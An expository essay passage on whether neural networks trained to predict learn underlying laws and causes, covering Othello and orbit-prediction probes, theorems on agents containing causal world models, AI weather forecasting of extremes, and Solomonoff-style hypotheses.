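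The states of an ε-machine are called causal states. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) justifies the name by saying that they capture the structure of the process and are not merely predictive, but their definition refers only to prediction. In *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, Travers and Crutchfield (2011) assign two pasts to the same state if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. For the two-state source, this gives one state for each length of run. None of these states corresponds to B, because no finite run of ones makes it certain that the source is in B.

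Someone could also build a device that really does count the 1s since its last 0 and emits a 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)), where n is the count. Its output would have exactly the same probabilities as that of the two-state source, so the two mechanisms are empirically equivalent, like Newton's two solar systems. Here, though, a person could open the box and see which mechanism is inside. An agent that sees only the symbols can forecast them as well as anyone could, but the symbols will never change its initial odds between the two mechanisms.

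## Do neural networks trained only to predict learn the laws behind their data?

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can examine its mechanism as well as its output. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes gradually to reduce the loss. Most networks that predict sequences are transformers. A transformer turns each item, or token, into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers can record these intermediate numbers, called activations, or overwrite them and see what changes.

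Several groups have trained networks only to predict sequences from a known source, then looked inside the networks for a representation of that source. They found a representation of a game board in one network and of the probabilities of hidden states in others. But a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly produced absurd results when researchers tested it on the force of gravity.

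### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to continue lists of moves with legal moves. It was trained only on the lists and was never given a board. The researchers then trained a non-linear probe, a small separate model, to predict what was on each square from the transformer's activations, and it did so with high accuracy. They could also change which moves the transformer predicted by editing its activations to match a different board.

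Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the probes were trained to classify each disc as black or white, while the network represented whether it belonged to the player about to move. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, and a weighted sum can't convert between the two codings. When the squares were labelled mine, yours or empty, linear probes were accurate by the fourth layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer.

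*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual view that such a network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. The board is a state rather than a law, but a network that keeps this representation up to date must have learned something that serves the same function as the rules for flipping discs.

### Probabilities for hidden states

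One way to predict the two-state source was to keep updating a probability for each hidden state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues found such probabilities in small transformers that had learned only to predict the next symbol. One of their sources had three hidden states, so each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, and a linear probe recovered this fractal from the 64 activations in the network's last layer. When the researchers shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the probe put everything in the middle of the triangle, which showed that it had not produced the pattern by itself.

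For this source, an observer can work out the state probabilities from the next-symbol forecast, so the probe may have found only the forecast. A better test uses a source that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that stored only its next-bit forecast would lose the first bit, which it needs to predict the third.

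Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next symbol kept more information about the state probabilities than that forecast required. They measured how far apart the network placed pairs of situations and compared this with two other distances, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. R² was 0.95 for the distance between the true state probabilities and only 0.31 for the distance between the next-symbol forecasts. They had to combine the activations of all layers to see this, because the last layer no longer contained the full pattern. The output requires only the next-symbol forecast, so a network can drop the other information in its final layers.

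Large language models do something similar with unfamiliar sources. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources, 30 of them newly designed. Without further training, the models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, and linear probes could then read the state probabilities from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing these probabilities with unrelated ones made the forecasts much worse, so the models were using the original probabilities.

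The researchers chose sources for which the models' forecasts were nearly optimal, but a predictor can achieve this without computing the state probabilities. In a typical case, the model they studied most closely did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Activations can evidently contain more information about a source than the forecasts show.

### Ten million solar systems

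In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on Kepler's task of predicting planets' positions would arrive at Newton's theory. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. They trained the transformer, which had 109 million parameters, on 20 billion tokens, only to predict the next one.

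The model predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m1 × m2 ÷ r², where m1 and m2 are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output this force, meaning they continued its training on a small set of examples with the new output. If the network already relied on something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They first gave it the force at 1% of the recorded positions in our solar system, and it predicted the force poorly at the other positions.

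They then fine-tuned it on data from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search through possible formulas, to find one that matched its answers. Five samples of answers led to five formulas, none close to Newton's law. Two of them, cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) and cos(cos(e^m2)), don't include the distance. For comparison, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities and had it answer the same questions. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's answers all five times.

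Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which is a single function of its input. The formula cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) also amounts to a constant force, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass and, with m1 in solar masses, it equals 0.5403 for all of them. The formulas are probably five failed attempts to summarise one complicated function.

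The test with 10,000 systems also required the network to predict forces that are hard to infer from orbits. A planet much lighter than its star moves the same way whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The researchers tried to compensate by giving the network two known forces from each orbit in the test.

Two other results still suggest that the failure is real. The network did badly in the test on our solar system even though the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave m1 ÷ e^r.

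### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity, and Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general way to test whether a network relies on a particular world model. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input sequence to a state. In Othello, the states are the possible boards. Their inductive bias probe uses many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each task and looks at how it extrapolates to new inputs.

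For Othello, each task assigned 0 or 1 to every board at random and gave the network 100 examples. No particular answer is correct for a board that wasn't among the examples, so the probe compares answers across 100 tasks instead. It uses two measures:

- **Respecting state.** Two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer.
- **Distinguishing state.** Two lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers.

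On either measure, a score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative one. A network that always outputs 0 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states at all, so a tester needs both scores.

The transformer's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer of the same design with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. In four other types of network, training on games raised the score for respecting state and lowered the score for distinguishing it. The orbit network did poorly on a version of the probe for continuous states, often treating orbits in very different states alike and orbits in similar states differently.

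Vafa and colleagues suspected that the Othello networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. They fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, and the boards it produced often contained errors but allowed exactly the right moves. On the probe, the transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network showed such a gap. The networks tend to merge boards that allow the same moves, although a score of 0.46 means they still often distinguish such boards.

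The finding that an Othello network merges boards with the same legal moves seems to conflict with the finding, by other researchers, that those boards can be read from its activations. A good predictor has to retain the difference between such boards, because their legal moves may differ a turn later. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied kept such differences in earlier layers and dropped them before the output. If Othello networks do the same, fine-tuning on a few examples may rely mostly on the last layers, where the difference is already gone. This is a conjecture, but it would make the two findings compatible.

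Training on games did help with new tasks when the networks had more examples. For instance, when the transformer had to identify which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time after learning to predict moves and 75% of the time without that training. The networks had learned a lot about the board, even if they didn't generalise from a few examples as though only the board mattered.

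### A network like Newton and a network like Kepler

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this layout only roughly. A linear probe on the lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. With positions this imprecise, a network will struggle to calculate a planet's distance from the sun, let alone the square of that distance.

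They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. A network that forecasts many steps ahead uses its own earlier forecasts as input, and small errors now grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. With this change, ordinary numbers led to better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tried. Their data were simpler than the original data, with a single planet and a fixed sun.

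A linear probe could still read the forces only approximately, so they also shortened the context, which is the number of past positions the network can see. For a short time step, Newton's laws imply

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Two past positions are therefore enough if the network can compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the forces and the elliptical orbit's parameters, such as its length and width, from networks with short and long contexts.

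| Past positions in context | R² for forces | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network seems to calculate forces, like Newton. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, like Kepler.

The network with the longer context predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. If each coordinate has noise of 0.1, the level that worked best in one of their experiments, a velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart has a typical error of 0.7 in each component. That error is large, since a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of only 1. Using a hundred positions averages out most of this noise.

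On this test, making the network more Newtonian made its forecasts worse. Someone who cared only about forecasts would choose the longer context and get a network that fits ellipses. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. They therefore supplied part of the answer, though much less than Lemos and colleagues, whose network recovered the law of gravity in 2023 with Newton's laws of motion built in.

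Kepler's ellipses are also correct for this data, because the simulated planets in both studies don't pull on each other. Every orbit is therefore an ellipse, and Kepler's and Newton's theories give the same positions. Real planets do disturb each other's orbits, which is how Le Verrier could infer Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus, but neither data set includes these disturbances.

Liu and colleagues understate what the network that fits ellipses has learned when they call it a curve-fitter as opposed to a physicist. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways to predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through the recorded angles. The other uses a few adjustable numbers to calculate where the earth and Mars are on their orbits, then derives the angles from those positions. The paper counts Kepler's step from a record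 of angles to a compact geometric model as a gain in understanding. By Kitcher's standard, too, one pattern that covers every planet explains something, even if Newton's pattern also covers falling stones.

### Information that a network has but doesn't use

A probe can recover information from a network's activations even if the network's forecasts don't depend on it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the activations almost perfectly. When they replaced only the energy in the activations with the energy from another state of the pendulum, the forecast of the next state hardly changed. The next position follows from the current position and velocity, so predicting it doesn't require knowing the energy.

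When they trained a new output on the same activations to report how high the pendulum would swing, that output did respond to the swap. Because that height depends on energy, the output was bound to respond, so the result is less surprising than they suggest. A comparison between two networks for waves is more convincing. A probe recovered the energy with an R² of only 0.13 from the network trained to predict the next state, and 0.99 from the one trained to output the energy. The next-state network barely represented energy, which physicists consider fundamental.

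A network can contain information without using it, and this can affect how well it performs. Liao and Cao also tested twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but six relied on the shortcut and were right only 14% of the time once it stopped working, while the other six were always right. The swap test distinguished the two groups in advance.

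By this standard, the evidence for the Othello board is good, because editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. The evidence that the two-position network uses forces is less complete. The formula for the next position is a good reason to expect that it does, but a linear probe can't confirm it.

Fine-tuning can also mislead. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* with a transformer of the same size. They left the network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force on orbits outside the range of its training data. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's. Fine-tuning had weakened the information about speed and distance that the network needed. In a simulation of exploding stars, fine-tuning instead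 overstated what the network had learned. The original network predicted badly and a linear probe found almost nothing, but the fine-tuned network still gave fairly good answers because it had learned the task from the new examples.

Internò and colleagues blame the collapse on narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system, where all planets orbit one sun, but not the test with 10,000 systems, whose stars varied in mass. Their probe was also off by about 25% on average, and the formula they extracted contained 1 ÷ r² plus an unexplained remainder. This shows that the network encoded only a rough approximation of the force, which is much less than Newton's law. A physicist who knew the law would not lose it after seeing a few examples from one solar system. The inductive bias probe is meant to measure what the network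 learns from new examples.

### Language models and video models

Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the text used to train large language models, so they don't have to discover it from orbits. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the force on it at ten of them. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but did not identify the force values as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three. But it shows that a model can be trained on text that states a law and still not apply that law to a table of numbers.

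In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025), language models forecast the motion of physical systems more accurately when they were given more of that motion as input, and some of their activations came to correlate with energy. Given the pendulum experiment, this correlation is weak evidence that the forecasts depend on energy.

A model can't rely on textbook knowledge if the laws in the test are false. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) showed models that handle both images and text a few collisions that violated conservation of momentum, then asked about similar collisions. The models were weak at inferring the altered law from the examples. Models trained only on video can't draw on textbooks either, and in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) they reproduced physical laws "to varying degrees".

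### Why the orbit network didn't find Newton's law

Prediction may not have required the networks to learn the deeper law. On data where every orbit is an ellipse, a network can't improve its forecasts by replacing Kepler's laws with Newton's, and in the experiments with different contexts it forecast better with ellipses. The wave network that ignored energy and the Othello networks that merged boards also fit this reading. Some networks do store more than they need for the next token, keeping differences that matter a step later. Networks seem to learn whatever improves their forecasts over the sequences they see, and a deeper law may not improve those forecasts further.

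The design of the network also made a difference. Liu and colleagues made the forces readable by changing the coordinates and the context, while still training the network to predict the next position. In another inductive bias probe task, networks had to track a position on a line with five places. A transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78, although both always predicted legal moves. But design alone can't explain why the more accurate forecaster used ellipses.

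The choice of test explains some of the disagreement between the studies, since fine-tuning can destroy information and a linear probe can find information the network never uses. It doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because even the more favourable test found only an approximate force in the orbit network.

The first of these three explanations seems to best explain the preference for Kepler over Newton. The second explains why the original network had trouble even with distances, and the third explains why its answers about forces looked so absurd.

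An experiment with heavier planets could test whether networks learn Newton's law when it improves their predictions. If the planets disturb each other noticeably, fixed ellipses no longer give the best forecasts, and a network would predict better by learning something closer to Newton's law. Researchers could train one network on such systems and another on systems with light planets, using ordinary coordinates and a long context for both. They could then edit each network's activations to replace the represented force on a planet with one from another state, and check whether the planet's predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

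If the swap works only in the network trained on heavy planets, the original data and goal were the problem. If it works in neither network, but one with a short context passes the test and also forecasts the heavy planets better, the long context was the problem. If the swap works but the network still gives absurd forces after fine-tuning, fine-tuning is a flawed test.

The network might also predict the heavy planets' motions well without using forces. Astronomers have long described disturbed orbits as ellipses that slowly change shape and direction, and a network could learn to do the same. In that case, even training it on data that contradict Kepler's laws would not ensure that it calculates forces.

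## When does good prediction require knowledge of causes?

Knowing whether one thing causes another matters for prediction once someone interferes with the system. An agent that only watches can learn exactly how often two things occur together and still not know whether either causes the other. The networks trained on simulated planetary orbits could forecast well without knowing what a push would do, because nobody pushed the planets off course.

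### The barometer

Suppose a barometer reads low on 30% of days. Storms follow 80% of low readings and 10% of other readings, so there is a storm on (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 31% of days. An agent that keeps a long record of readings and storms will find these proportions:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low reading | 24% | 6% |
| Other reading | 7% | 63% |

One hypothesis is that readings cause storms. The reading is low on 30% of days, and the chance of a storm is 80% if it is low and 10% if it is not. The opposite hypothesis is that storms cause readings. A storm occurs on 31% of days, and the reading is low on 77.4% of stormy days and 8.7% of other days. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the four combinations of reading and weather, and both have an average log loss of 1.43 bits per day, so no record of readings and storms alone can favour either.

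A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the barometer needle and the storm. Because the needle drops first, and people often take what comes first to be the cause, the order of events can lead them to conclude wrongly that the needle causes the storm.

Suppose somebody forces the barometer's needle down. Storms still come on 31% of such days. An agent that thinks readings cause storms will forecast 80% and lose an average of 1.70 bits per day on the weather, while one that knows they don't will forecast 31% and lose 0.89.

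Forcing the needle down is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because it sets the reading from outside, whatever the air pressure is. Researchers write "do" for such a change, so in this example

P(storm | low) = 0.8, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.31

The two numbers differ because of confounding, in which two things share a common cause, so their correlation doesn't reflect the effect of one on the other. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. Struggling students shouldn't conclude that they ought to work less, because talent probably explains both the short hours and the good grades.

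More data of the same kind won't remove confounding. Lange and Kording argue that a learner needs either outside knowledge about which causes are plausible or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. Setting a barometer's needle by hand for ten days would, on average, shift the odds by a factor of about 270 against the hypothesis that its readings cause storms, while a million days of ordinary observation would not shift them at all.

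Passive data can sometimes reveal the direction of causation when there are more than two variables. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both make a lawn wet, and neither affects the other. Over all days, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but on days when the lawn is wet, the absence of rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on. If the wet lawn caused both of them, they would normally be related over all days. This inference assumes that there is no hidden common cause and that no effects cancel exactly.

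### Agents that adapt to interventions

An agent that must do well both on ordinary days and when somebody forces the needle needs to know more than what is in the table. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe an environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff.

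The theorem covers interventions that change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing or reversing it, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which one is in force. If it decides optimally under all of them, an observer who knows its decisions, the payoffs and the list of variables can work out the whole diagram and its probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. If the agent has some regret, the observer gets an approximation. When regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the diagram may omit weak causal links.

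The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a ferry captain gains 1 point for sailing in calm weather, loses 1 for sailing into a storm and gets 0 for staying in port. The best policy is to sail whenever a storm is less than 50% likely. An experimenter now forces the needle down every day and, on a random share q of days, somehow creates a storm as well. The captain knows q but not which days the experimenter will choose. If p is the chance of a storm when someone only forces the needle down, then

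chance of a storm = q + (1 − q) × p

An optimal captain stops sailing when this reaches 50%, which happens at q = 27.5%. An observer who sees the captain switch there can solve the equation to get p = 31%. If the captain switches at the same point when the experimenter forces the needle up, the needle has no effect on storms. Similar experiments on the other variables reveal the rest of the diagram.

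A captain who thought low readings cause storms would stay in port even at q = 0 and lose an expected 0.38 points a day. If the captain's regret never exceeds 0.1, the observer's estimate of p must lie between 23% and 37%.

Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the payoff, just as sailing doesn't change the weather. They expect the result to hold without this assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension. They also assume that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. If staying in port were always best, the captain wouldn't need to know about storms. The theorem excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable makes the outcome more erratic without changing the average payoff.

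They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret. Together, the two results imply that, without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee low regret using only the four percentages in the barometer table. Those percentages fit several causal diagrams, which call for different decisions when somebody forces the needle.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to learn about an intervention through their senses, while the agent in the theorem receives it as an input. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. This is correct, but an agent that can't tell whether a needle was forced down or fell on its own will have high regret, and the theorem implies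 nothing about what such an agent knows.

The post's other objection is that "world model" is a misleading name. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but this doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to make them. Economists can likewise work out a utility function from someone's consistent bets, even if the person has never calculated a utility. The objection seems right, because the theorem only shows what information the agent's decisions contain. An observer has to look inside the agent to learn how it makes them.

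### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue goals in a single environment. At each step, the agent sees the environment's current state and takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

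A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room and returning to a charging station, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has to be able to achieve every goal of up to n subgoals. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it may fall short. Anyone who can ask the agent to pursue different goals, and watch what it does, can then estimate the probability p of any transition, with

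error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for a transition with probability p = 0.3. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error is at most 0.005, which is five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of goals and know very little about rare events.

As in the earlier proof, the observer looks for the point where the robot's choice switches. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door 30% of the time. The observer lets it choose between two goals for its next 100 presses: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot shows its choice by its first action. An optimal robot chooses "more than r" when r is 29 or less and "at most r" when r is 30 or more, so the observer learns that the probability is about 0.3. Even a robot that only has to do half as well as possible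 must switch between 28 and 32.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

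The original proof requires an agent that never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For agents that may act at random, δ must be below 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two door goals would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would contain no information about the door.

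The model the observer recovers includes the effects of the agent's actions but not every causal relation. If two parts of a state change in the same step, the transition probabilities usually don't show whether one affects the other. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They also accept that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether the agent uses it to plan.

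The agent in these theorems, like Deutsch's oracle, has to answer many questions before anyone learns much from it. But the proofs also specify which questions to ask, which the oracle's owners had to work out themselves.

An agent that tries only to minimise its log loss on a fixed stream of inputs meets neither theorem's conditions, since it doesn't have to adapt to interventions or achieve goals. It might still learn about causes. If the stream records the results of randomly chosen actions, predicting those results well requires knowing what the actions do. Otherwise, the agent may never have a reason to separate cause from correlation.

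An agent whose goals involve only the next step doesn't need to learn such a model either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can always choose the best action for an immediate result without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a practical test of whether accurate prediction carries over to new conditions. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. As *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, these equations apply equally to record-breaking and ordinary storms, whereas an AI model has only a few decades of weather to learn from.

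Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015 (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). One version learned from all the data. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest, and for others they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested all versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

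All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one that had seen no strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Someone who compared only the global scores would not have noticed this failure. However, Sun and colleagues found that the model showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after learning from strong storms in another.

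In 2026, Zhang and colleagues made the first global assessment of AI forecasts for record-breaking weather and concluded that AI models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions. *Beyond the record* disputes this and notes that the earlier concerns came from studies of deterministic forecasts, which give a single value. The type of forecast could matter a great deal. If temperatures of 36 and 44 degrees are equally likely, a model that minimises squared error will forecast 40, and so fail to predict that an existing record of 42 could be broken, even if it judged the chances correctly.

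The evidence from probabilistic models is more favourable. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that these models missed far fewer heat records than the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models improved on the European centre's forecasts, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than worldwide. Another system, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, it can forecast a storm's path more than a day further ahead than the best global models with the same accuracy, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

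These results show that AI models can forecast severe weather very well, but they don't overturn the 2025 experiment. A heat record in one place may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so a model could have learned from similar weather elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses this possibility for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. The heat-record study doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation or show whether AI models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record.

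A model can fail to extrapolate even if it has learned the relevant causes. It might have learned that warm water strengthens cyclones but still predict the wrong values for winds outside its training data. The experiment with the missing storms is better evidence that a model with a high average score can still make large errors in rare conditions.

### Training agents to predict the results of their actions

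If acting well requires a model of the environment, training an agent to predict what its actions will do might help. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. One test used ALFWorld, a text-based game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

They rewarded one copy of the model for predictions that resembled the true next observation, a second for predictions that resembled a real observation from an unrelated moment, and a third by coin toss. They compared all three with the untrained model.

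| Reward during training | Accurate predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Similarity to the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Similarity to an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on unrelated observations made the model's predictions much worse, but it still solved three times as many tasks in one attempt as the untrained model. Training on true observations instead raised the success rate by less than three more percentage points. When the models had to come up with actions without a list of permitted ones, the one trained on true observations solved only 9.0% of tasks in one attempt, while the other two solved 14.5% and 14.3%.

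Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better predictions. Che and colleagues found that all the trained models considered more alternative actions and got stuck in loops less often. In the main test, the untrained model repeated itself in 25% of its steps, compared with 2% to 3% for the three trained copies.

The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem about goals, which implies that an agent close to the best possible on many goals must contain information about its environment. None of these models came close to that standard, and the theorem allows an agent to have this information and still act badly. For example, the model could correctly predict that a cold apple needs a microwave and still go to the sink. A larger model might make better use of its predictions, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

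### The ideal gas law

An agent may predict the results of interventions correctly and still lack an explanation. The ideal gas law is

pressure × volume = amount of gas × constant × temperature

with temperature measured from absolute zero. If somebody pushes in a piston until a gas has half its volume, and keeps its temperature the same, the law correctly predicts that the pressure will double. If somebody heats a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, it correctly predicts a 10% rise. But the law doesn't mention molecules. The kinetic theory of gases explains the pressure by molecules hitting the walls. In half the volume they hit each patch of wall twice as often, which is why the pressure doubles.

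On Woodward's account, the law explains the rise in pressure because it can be used to work out what would happen under different interventions. Hempel also thought that a law about heated gases could explain why a balloon swells. Neither explanation will satisfy someone who wants to know what produces the pressure. Knowing what an intervention will do is enough for explanation on some accounts, but not on those that require a mechanism.

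The ideal gas law is also an incomplete guide to interventions. Suppose somebody quickly halves the volume of air in an insulated cylinder. The pressure rises to about 2.6 times its original value and the absolute temperature to about 1.3 times. The law predicts that the ratio of pressure to temperature will double, but not how much either will rise. At very high pressures the law fails, because molecules take up space and attract one another. An agent that knew only the law would have to discover these limits from new data, while one that knew about molecules could expect them.

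## Does the agent model the world or only its own inputs?

An agent's inputs might be only readings from a pressure gauge. If the agent knew about molecules, it would have a hypothesis about things that never appear among those inputs. In Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis is a program that prints the agent's inputs. It isn't obvious that such a program can be about molecules, or about anything else outside the agent. If it can't, even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would have only accurate predictions of its inputs, which is all an instrumentalist asks of a theory.

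### What a program is about

One objection is that a program is just a list of operations on numbers. A line that multiplies two numbers could calculate a force from a mass and an acceleration, or electrical power from a current and a voltage. Naming the variables "mass" and "acceleration" doesn't change the program's output. Physics students learn from teachers and laboratories what the symbols in an equation stand for, but Solomonoff induction has no such step.

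The usual reply is that the shortest program that produces a long and varied stream of inputs may simulate a world and then pick out what an observer in that world would receive. Parts of the simulation would move and collide as molecules do, and the simulated gauge would respond to them. On this view, the match in structure makes the program about molecules, even if nothing in it is labelled "molecule".

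Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, formalizes this reply with two programs. One prints the whole history of a universe as a string of bits. The other reads that string and extracts the inputs of one observer, such as a video camera. Hutter chooses the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the inputs so far.

The length of the second program matters because some theories of the universe are very short but useless for prediction. A program that prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on will eventually produce output containing every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But an observer can't use the output to predict anything without knowing where to look in it, and specifying the location takes about as many bits as the record itself.

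In a universe like ours, the observer's place takes far fewer bits. Hutter estimates them by imagining numbered lists:

| What to pick out | Number of candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The sun | 3 × 10^22 stars that have ever existed | 75 |
| The earth | 8 planets | 3 |
| One person | 7 billion people | 33 |

The address takes 111 bits in total. Hutter guesses that a program for gravity and the standard model of particle physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, so the address adds less than 0.1%. A rival hypothesis that treats one input in ten as noise would lose 111 bits within 237 inputs.

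The estimate of 111 bits is too low because Hutter leaves out the part of the second program that must recognise stars and people in a simulation made of particles, and then read the signals in one person's nerves. That part might take many thousands of bits, but a long enough stream of inputs can make up for any fixed number.

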